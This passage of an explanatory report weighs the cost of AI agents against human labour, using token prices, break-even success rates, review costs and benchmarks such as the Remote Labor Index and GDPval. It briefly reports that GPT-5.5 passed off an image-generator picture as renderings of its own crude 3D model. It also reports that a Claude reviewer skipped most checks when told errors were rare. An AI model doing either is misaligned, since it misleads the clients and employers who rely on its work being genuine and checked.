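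This could reverse the result for the small bakery. Suppose each check uses 2,000 tokens for a photograph of some ingredients and the instructions for checking it, and 100 tokens for the model's answer. At the November prices, one check costs $0.02. Fifty checks a day, 300 days a year, cost $300, compared with $14,000 for the bakers' time. That leaves plenty of money for cameras and some set-up work.

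The model would still have to detect spoiled ingredients as well as a baker does, and the bakery would still have to cut the hours it pays for. Six percent of five bakers' time is less than a third of one baker's time, so the bakery may keep all five and give each slightly less work.

Some set-up cost also remains because a general model lacks the firm's private information. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and doubt that the developer of a general model would ever have the data for that. A firm can now partly get around this by sending its catalogue with each request, but it pays to process the catalogue every time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a catalogue of 500,000 tokens costs $4 to process the first time and $0.20 for each later request while it stays in the cache. This turns part of the fixed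 cost into a cost per task, which suits a firm with few requests better than one with millions.

### AI bills that exceed salaries

Some companies spend more on AI than on staff, even though tokens are this cheap. In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that for the deep learning team there "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes him and reports, citing The Information, that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for the year.

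*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports monthly token bills above $150,000 for some heavy users. It also cites a software engineer in Stockholm who told The New York Times that they probably spent more than a salary on Claude. By June, the companies that used AI most heavily were spending about $7,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). That is $90,000 a year, more than the full cost of a US bookkeeper. Uber had meanwhile capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month.

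None of these figures compares the cost of a task with what a person would have charged for it. Catanzaro's remark is about a team's total spending. A deep learning team needs computing power to train and test models whether or not it uses agents, and extra employees could not replace that computing power.

Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, had the largest bill, at $1.3 million in OpenAI charges over 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI, where Steinberger works, covered it. The money paid for about 100 coding agents running at the same time. If they all ran day and night, each cost about $18 an hour, less than half the full hourly cost of a bookkeeper. Whether that was a good price depends on how much useful software an agent produces in an hour, which the bill doesn't show.

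Total spending can rise while each task gets cheaper, if the number of tasks grows enough. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 runs for a total of $146, or $2.56 per success. Its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 58 for $75, or $1.29 per success. A firm that switched to the newer model and tripled its workload would spend about 50% more in total, although each result would cost half as much. An employer may still reject work that passes an automatic test, and neither price includes the cost of review.

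People do seem to ask for more work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the total over 230 working days is $138,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Much of the agents' work probably replaces nobody, since OpenAI could hardly have hired three more researchers for each one it had.

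Some employers also encouraged heavy use for its own sake. Landymore reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, though both companies have since dropped their rankings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. Nvidia profits when other companies use more computing, so its executives' enthusiasm for large AI bills is weak evidence that the spending is worthwhile.

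The complaints still deserve to be taken seriously. An Uber executive said that AI had not produced clear productivity gains to match its cost. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) describes the same problem at many companies in November, when token prices were falling. Two consulting firms had questioned the month before whether the spending could last, according to *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026). A company that keeps all its staff and spends an additional $7,500 a month on AI for each of them has to get a lot of extra work in return.

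### Falling prices and longer runs

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling quickly, but the newest agents take on longer tasks and use more tokens on each, which adds to the cost per task.

Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). The price halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Better models also get more done per token, so token prices understate how fast the cost of a given result is falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that this cost falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year.

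One of Epoch AI's examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer 27% of them correctly. In December, its successor GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that the estimated decline may be too large for real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

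Longer runs, however, raise the cost disproportionately, because an agent's model processes the earlier steps again at each new step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of ten steps involves 110,000 input tokens, while a run of 100 steps involves about 10 million, or about 90 times as many. Without a cache, the input would cost $0.88 for the short run and $81 for the long one at Fable 5.2's prices. Caching reduces these costs to about $0.18 and $3.60.

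In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. Ord used a chart from METR that relates the money spent on an agent to its time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord divided the money by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, then compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

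At their most economical, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the engineer's rate, and failed half the time. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising with ability, and that METR's trend therefore shows what is possible some time before it is affordable.

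That conclusion looks too strong. Ord noted that the chart covers few models and that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, with estimates that may be several times too high. The method also tends to overstate costs, because the chart shows how much an agent is allowed to spend on a task, and an agent that finishes early spends less. Suppose an agent needs $2 for most 90-minute tasks but $15 for a few four-hour ones. Its successes on the long tasks help raise its measured horizon to 90 minutes, so the method divides $15 by 1.5 hours and gets $10 an hour, even though most 90-minute tasks cost $1.33 an hour.

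Even if Ord's highest figure is right, the delay it implies is short. An agent that costs $350 an hour has to become about three times cheaper to match the $120 engineer, which takes six to eight months at Epoch AI's rate of five to ten times a year. To match the $43 bookkeeper, it has to become eight times cheaper, which takes 11 to 16 months. So for computer work, inference should usually become cheaper than a worker within a year or two of AI being able to do the task. Review doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast, because it is human labour.

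Spending won't necessarily fall when prices do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, because it would multiply their use by about 4,000 in a year, while the world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6 times in a year.

### How local wages move the threshold

Providers charge about the same for tokens in every country, but wages vary widely, so the same agent can be cheaper than a worker in one country and more expensive in another. For this reason, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measures exposure separately for each task in each country. It counts a task as exposed only if existing technology can do it well, reliably and cost-effectively enough.

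The table below shows how large the effect can be in the invoice example. In every row, the work still takes a person ten minutes, review takes two minutes of the same person's time, and set-up, upkeep and tokens cost the same. The top two rows use US pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with benefits and overhead added as before. The bottom three use round numbers for places where office work costs less.

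| Full labour cost per hour | Person's cost per invoice | Invoices a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $58 (US office supervisor) | $9.73 | 1,400 |
| $43 (US bookkeeping clerk) | $7.10 | 2,000 |
| $20 | $3.33 | 4,700 |
| $10 | $1.67 | 11,200 |
| $5 | $0.83 | 37,200 |

When wages fall from $43 to $5 an hour, labour becomes less than nine times cheaper, but the volume needed to break even rises more than eighteenfold. The tokens cost $0.38 in every row, so they offset a larger share of the labour saving as wages fall. Below about $2.85 an hour, the agent doesn't pay for itself at any volume. Local engineers might do the set-up for less than $20,000, which would reduce the rise in break-even volume but not remove it.

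Cheaper inference matters more at low wages for the same reason. If its price halved, the firm paying $43 an hour would break even at about 1,900 invoices instead of 2,000, and the firm paying $5 at about 22,400 instead of 37,200.

A US firm can also hire in the cheaper country. A contractor at $10 an hour would process an invoice for $1.67, before the cost of managing someone remotely. The agent costs $2.01 per invoice, even at 50,000 invoices a year, when a US bookkeeper checks its work. If the contractor checks the agent's work instead, review falls to $0.33 and the total to $0.93, less than either alternative. The US bookkeeper can lose the work in both cases, but the cheapest arrangement still requires a person to spend two minutes on every invoice.

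## How often AI must succeed to save money

The cost formula for a single task applies only if every AI result passes review. When a result fails, the employer pays for the attempt and must also pay a person to redo the work, or bear the damage if nobody notices the failure. AI therefore saves money only if it succeeds often enough for the savings to exceed the cost of its failures.

### The break-even success rate

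Suppose a person would do a task for h dollars. An AI attempt costs c, and having a person review it costs v. If the attempt has failed, the reviewer notices with probability q, and a person then redoes the task for h. If the reviewer misses the failure, the employer loses L, which covers everything that follows from using the bad work. The average failure therefore costs

K = qh + (1 − q)L

If the AI's success rate is p, using it costs c + v + (1 − p)K on average. That is less than h when

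p > 1 − (h − c − v) / K

The Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, provides some of the numbers for an example. Professionals charged $143,991 for its 240 projects, or about $600 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The example assumes that review costs $60 per project, which pays for almost an hour and a half of a bookkeeper's time.

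If the reviewer catches every failure, K is $600 and the AI has to succeed 35% of the time. If the reviewer misses 10% of failures and each missed failure costs $6,000, K rises to $1,140 and the AI has to succeed about 66% of the time.

Fable 5's work was good enough on only 15.8% of the projects. At that rate and the full $150, the average project would cost $715 with AI, even if the reviewer caught every failure, compared with $600 for the professional alone.

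The $150 overstates what Fable 5 spent. The Center for AI Safety set the cap high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it, and gives no average. The required rate falls as the AI's cost falls:

| AI cost per project | Required rate, every failure caught | Required rate, a tenth missed |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 35% | 66% |
| $75 | 23% | 59% |
| $35 | 16% | 56% |
| $0 | 10% | 53% |

Fable 5 would break even at about $35 a project if the reviewer caught every failure. If the reviewer missed a tenth of them, using the model would lose money even if it were free.

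Prices also vary widely around the $600 average, and half of the projects cost $200 or less. At the spending cap, an attempt and its review cost $210, so AI would lose money on those projects even if it never failed. AI may also succeed more often on cheap projects. In the benchmark's first round, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value.

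### When a firm can predict the failures

These calculations assume the firm gives every project to the AI. Suppose it has 1,000 projects at $600 each, and the AI would succeed at 158 of them. If the firm tries the AI on all of them and catches every failure, it loses about $115,000. If it knows in advance which 158 will succeed and gives the same AI only those, it saves about $62,000.

The firm can save money without predicting perfectly which projects the AI will complete. Suppose its managers pick 200 projects that look suitable and the AI succeeds at half of them. The firm saves $18,000 if it catches every failure, but loses $36,000 if it misses a tenth of the failures. Even if the AI's average success rate across all tasks is low, the firm can still save money if it can identify a group of tasks where the AI succeeds often enough.

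Some measures of savings are calculated as if the client knew in advance which projects the AI would fail. For example, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page counts a failed project as zero savings. In practice, the client would pay for the failed attempt and for someone to check it, so the measure is closer to an upper limit on what a client could save.

Thompson notes that a real system, like the imagined $1 system, might fail at certain kinds of task or at random. A firm can't avoid random failures by choosing which projects to give the system, but it can try a failed project again.

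### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. To reach the 66% success rate needed in the freelance example, an agent would have to get about 99.6% of steps right.

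This formula underestimates success rates because mistakes can often be fixed. For example, a bookkeeping agent that posts an invoice to the wrong account may detect the error when the totals don't match. If the agent that gets 99% of steps right finds and fixes half of its mistakes, its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%.

A firm can also rerun the task when the AI fails. In the freelance example, each attempt plus its review costs $210. If the AI succeeds half the time and the reviewer catches every failure, trying once and then hiring a person if the AI fails costs $510 on average, while retrying until the AI succeeds costs $420. But retrying doesn't lower the success rate needed to save money. At a 35% success rate, the firm would pay for an average of almost three attempts per success, or $600, which is what the person charges.

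Retries become much more useful when software can check the result. Suppose an attempt costs $10, an automatic test costs almost nothing, and a person reviews only the version that passes. An AI that succeeds one time in ten would then cost an average of $160 per finished task, with $100 going to attempts and $60 to the review. Programmers can often write such tests for code, but no such test exists for whether a client will like a logo. Retries also don't help with tasks the model can't do at all.

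### What MIT FutureTech found about text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly AI's success rate falls as ordinary office tasks get longer. The researchers took tasks from the O\*NET database and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, including all the necessary information. The researchers gave these examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and asked for answers of no more than 700 words.

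People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations.

Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without changes. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The most capable models produced usable work about two thirds of the time, according to Thompson, who worked on the study.

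On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at almost everything. The data look like a rising tide, because newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and a task that took ten times as long had a success rate only about seven percentage points lower. The fitted curve gives roughly 63% for one-hour tasks and 57% for ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour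 tasks in a row, and failing any of them ruined the result, the success rate would be about 1%.

METR, by contrast, found that the log-odds of success fell about four times as steeply with task length on its research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues think this may be because those tasks are more deterministic. In their model, success falls more steeply when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another.

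The test format probably contributes to the flat curve too. Every model wrote one short answer, even for tasks that would have taken a person ten hours, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent can take hundreds of actions without going wrong. But short answers aren't the only reason for the flat curve, because success also doesn't fall with project length on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects.

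The grades measure whether an experienced reader would accept the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it is correct. If the true success rate is 50% and readers overlook 40% of failures, they will accept 70% of answers. The study also supplied all the information each task needed, which an employer would often have to gather first. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens, the study's lead author, warned that the success rates don't imply firms can or should automate that share of tasks today.

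Even so, a two-thirds success rate may be enough to save money. The median task in the study takes a person 2.75 hours, which costs $117 at the bookkeeper's rate. Suppose the AI costs $1 and review takes 27% as long as doing the task, or about $32. If the reviewer catches every failure, the firm breaks even when the AI succeeds 28% of the time. If the reviewer misses a tenth of failures and each missed failure costs $1,170, the firm breaks even at 62%. At a two-thirds success rate, the firm would save about $45 per task if the reviewer catches every failure and $10 if the reviewer misses a tenth.

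If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. That success rate would be high enough for many tasks where failures cost little, but too low for those where a rare mistake is very expensive.

### What it costs to check the work

The reviewer often needs the same expertise as the person the AI would replace. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison of finished work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), by the independent researcher Lijo, uses the GDPval data to calculate how much review time limits the savings. An expert needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review one, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to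 produce a draft. Even if every draft were acceptable, an expert using GPT-5 could therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast.

The break-even formula also applies to time. If experts catch every failure, GPT-5 must succeed on more than 28% of tasks to save them any time. Graders preferred its work to the expert's in 39% of cases. If experts redo the other 61%, GPT-5 saves them about 11% of their time, much less than the "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement suggests. The saving could be larger, since some rejected drafts need only small changes.

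Review was quicker for the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version. An employer using AI in place of a professional wouldn't have that version. If review in the freelance example cost 27% as much as the work, as in GDPval, it would cost $162 instead of $60. The required success rate would then be 52% if reviewers caught every failure, and 75% if they missed a tenth of them.

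A reviewer who works faster may also miss more failures. In the freelance example, catching 99% of failures instead of 90% lowers the required success rate from 66% to 40%, while catching only 80% raises it to 77%. Even experts don't always recognise the better work. In GDPval, experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, although some of the disagreement was about style.

Catching an error doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed correctly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags errors in US food-assistance payments and people correct them. In the main version, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64% of detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60% worsens the results by about the same amount. People also spend time on corrections that fail.

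The measured success rate also depends on the reviewers' standard. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write notes on medical consultations. The share of notes flagged as faulty ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the review standard. The success rate a vendor reports is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what counted as a failure.

An employer can choose how long to spend checking an AI's drafts. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and a missed error wastes ten hours. The best checking time is about 18 minutes per draft if 30% of drafts contain an error, and 12 minutes if 10% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because further checking would take more time than it saves. Under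 these assumptions, a better model at first saves time without reducing the share of drafts that go out with an error.

Once the AI succeeds often enough, reviewing its work costs more than it saves. In the freelance example where the reviewer misses a tenth of failures, this happens at a success rate of about 98.8%. Between 66% and 98.8%, AI saves money but still needs a human reviewer.

The cutoff depends on how much an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for entries that software reads from financial documents. Suppose having a person check an entry costs $1, and 0.5% of checked entries are still wrong. If an error costs $100, a person should check any entry with less than a 98.5% chance of being right, but the cutoff falls to 49.5% if an error costs $2.

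The freelance client would also have to audit many projects before concluding that the AI's work doesn't need checking. To be 95% confident that the AI fails on fewer than 1.2% of projects, the client would need to audit about 240 in a row without finding a failure. At $60 each, those audits would cost more than $14,000, and the result would apply only to that kind of project.

### Whether AI can check AI

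An AI reviewer costs far less than a human one. In the study of medical scribes, the model calls to find and verify errors in 565 notes cost about $530, or less than a dollar a note. In *VeriHarness* (2026), using AI to select the best of several attempts cost $1.44 to $3.92 per task, depending on the model.

AI reviewers can also raise the success rate, but the gains shrink quickly with more rounds of review. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents attempted command-line tasks and revised their work after an AI critic checked it. One round of criticism gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt, and two rounds gave 65.6% at $0.61. The second round cost about $5 for each additional success, which saves money if each failure requires an hour of human work. Four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77, or about $32 for each additional success compared with two rounds. One model got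 worse after the second round.

An AI reviewer may have the same weaknesses as the AI it checks. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted two to three times as many projects from new models as human evaluators did. If an employer relied on a judge like that, many failed projects would reach clients.

An AI reviewer can also check too little of another AI system's work when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had a Claude model check financial figures in briefs after planting errors in some of them. When Lijo correctly told the reviewer that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it caught all of them. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it skipped most of the checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it not to rely on the stated rate made little difference. The experiment was small and tested only one reviewer model, but the same problem could plausibly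 occur in a firm that tells its AI reviewer how reliable the other AI has been.

Adding a second model to review the work sometimes wastes money. In another of Lijo's tests, a cheaper model wrote the briefs and a stronger one checked them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone, and neither arrangement produced any errors.

### Human workers make mistakes too

The break-even formula treats the person's work as perfect, which is unfair to AI. Banerjee and colleagues include human errors in their cost comparison for this reason. If a person makes an unnoticed mistake at rate e, and each one costs L, then the real cost of human work is h + eL. Replacing h with this larger figure throughout the formula lowers the success rate that AI needs. In the freelance example with a tenth of AI failures missed:

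| Unnoticed human mistakes | Real cost of human work | Required AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 | 66% |
| 2% | $720 | 59% |
| 5% | $900 | 51% |
| 15.5% | $1,530 | 33% |

The 15.5% error rate comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalysed. Management consultants working without AI got one business problem right 84.5% of the time. That rate applies to a single difficult task, so it is weak evidence of how often freelancers or bookkeepers make mistakes.

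The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how often freelancers fail, because it includes only projects that a professional completed successfully. If one freelancer in ten delivered unusable work and the client had to pay for a replacement, the average finished project would cost $667 instead of $600. Assuming every AI failure is caught, this higher cost would lower the success rate AI needs to save money from 35% to about 31%, still twice Fable 5's measured rate.

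Human mistakes strengthen the case for AI only if AI makes fewer or less expensive mistakes. In the consulting experiment, people who used GPT-4 finished 18% to 30% sooner, but were right only 60% to 71% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The researchers had deliberately chosen a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, and the consultants who used it had no way of knowing that.

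## Tests of AI on paid knowledge work

An employer who has worked out the break-even success rate still needs to know how often AI succeeds, and most AI tests don't help much with that. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but that test consists of graduate-level science questions, which bookkeepers aren't paid to answer.

A test of whether AI can replace workers should use work that someone paid for, because exercises written for a test tend to come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. It should compare the AI's result with the paid worker's, which meets a standard the client has already accepted. People should judge the results as a client would. The testers should also record what the worker charged and what the AI cost.

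Few tests do all of this. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of the closest for Epoch AI in February:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Exercises by professionals | Exercises by professionals |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Standard | A freelancer's finished work | An expert's finished work | A checklist of facts |
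| Judge | People | People | An AI model |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already done. They advertised on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, and paid freelancers an average of $41 for a copy of a past project. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. After checking and cleaning, the final set had 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

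The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. That is roughly half the full labour cost of the US bookkeeper, so AI has to undercut fairly cheap labour here. The freelancers reported the prices and hours themselves, and most of the prices are a few years old.

The choice of projects has a large effect on the score. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out work that needs physical presence, a team, conversation with the client, or a long wait to see whether it succeeded, which probably makes the index easier for AI than freelance work as a whole. But they also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and this makes the index harder. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, 3D modelling, architecture and audio, and none are from Upwork's accounting and bookkeeping category.

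Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or consider it better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority judge the AI's result acceptable. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators forgive small flaws in the AI's result if the professional's has similar ones.

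Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because nearly every project failed. Two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's audits are more reassuring. Its members re-examined every result that evaluators had accepted, and two of them rejudged a sample of 50 projects and found none wrongly rejected. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's entire score at the time.

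Evaluators also know which version is the professional's, and their training covers the common faults of AI work. They may therefore judge AI work more harshly than a client who didn't know who did the job.

### The rise from 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Across all agents, evaluators found that 46% of results were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Some failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a brief that asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as AI improves and its mistakes become harder to spot, which would raise review costs just as agents begin to succeed often enough to be useful.

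By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5 scores 15.8% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, *AISN #76*, give an earlier figure of 16.1%. The earlier figure came from an incomplete test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 of 218 projects and 15.8% to 38 of 240, so the lower figure appears to cover the full set and is the better one to use. With only 240 projects, chance alone gives the score a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%.

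Neither organisation appears to have published a score for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 or the other models released since July. The best current rate is probably higher than 15.8%.

The agents also had far more resources in July than in the first round. In the first round, most had an hour per project by default and spent an average of $2.34. In July they had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a spending cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

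Better conditions can't explain the whole rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, according to Brand and Burnham, but scored only about 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 worked under the same conditions as Fable 5, except that it had a lower spending cap, and completed about half as many projects.

It isn't clear whether the cost per accepted project has fallen. At $2.34 per attempt and a 2.5% success rate, each project that a client would accept costs about $94. At a 15.8% success rate, the cost per accepted project is lower only if an attempt costs less than about $15. Fable 5's $150 cap suggests that its average cost per attempt was well above that.

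In one project that AI passed in the first round, a client wanted two Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The client provided photographs of the recipes and the exact wording, including a coupon code. Manus used an image generator to combine them into seasonal designs, and evaluators judged the result acceptable.

In one project that Fable 5 failed, the client wanted the same engagement ring with a differently cut centre stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone in place, were crudely rounded. Though someone glancing at the pictures could easily have missed this fault, the center concluded that a client wouldn't accept the ring.

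The index's automated judge also misses faults of this kind, and it overrated new models. The researchers had set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of older models' projects as people did, 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use such a judge to choose between two AI systems. But a judge calibrated on older models can't be trusted to decide whether a newer model's work is acceptable.

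GPT-5.5's attempt at a bathroom design shows why it is hard for AI agents to judge this kind of work. The client wanted a 3D model of the room and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't made from the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it, and AI agents are still bad at operating that kind of software.

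AI was, if anything, slightly more likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. For example, a skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it to a professional standard. Some digital art and coding that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. Brand and Burnham found that the long projects in the index seem to be long mostly because of fiddly detail. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model and five short animations of a pair of earbuds.

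### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer, from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and had professionals write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list and makes sure it meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim.

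Experts then compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They choose the better one or call it a tie.

In GDPval's first results, from 2025, experts preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%, which gives the 74% in the table above. If the 47% excludes ties, it should be compared with the 60%. GDPval was closer to its ceiling than the other two tests, and OpenAI didn't include it in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September.

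OpenAI's claim that the models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts doesn't include the cost of reviewing the models' work. An average task would cost $287 at the bookkeeper's rate. A model's draft would cost about $3 at a hundredth of that price, but checking it would cost another $77.

Better drafts help much more than cheaper ones. With GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74%, experts would save about 46% of their time instead of 11%, if drafting and review take as long as they did with GPT-5. That is a large saving for any firm whose work resembles GDPval's tasks, but far below a factor of 100.

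Each GDPval task either supplies all the information needed or requires the model to find it on the web, so the test doesn't measure the time an employee spends finding out what the boss wants. More than half the tasks depend on web research, and some of these become easier over time. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what happened, but a model tested now can look it up. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks have this problem.

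Preferring one report to another is also a weaker endorsement than paying for it. An expert might prefer the AI's version because it is better laid out, and there is little public information about what OpenAI did to prevent that.

### APEX-Agents, OSWorld and GDPx

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests models on 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, whereas in most tests it gets a tidy folder. In one task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains material on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe.

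An AI model grades the answers against a list of facts, without a professional's version for comparison, so a correct answer in an unusable document could pass. The task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so they may not represent what bankers and lawyers normally do.

The best score in February was 30%, from Opus 4.6. By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 75.5%, and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, so part of the rise may come from changes to the tasks. It has also added an accounting test that uses accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, which is closer to the bookkeeper's job than anything in the Remote Labor Index.

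OSWorld tests how well AI can operate a computer through its ordinary windows and menus, a skill many of these jobs depend on. This matters for replacing workers because many firms use old programs that software can't easily control any other way. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

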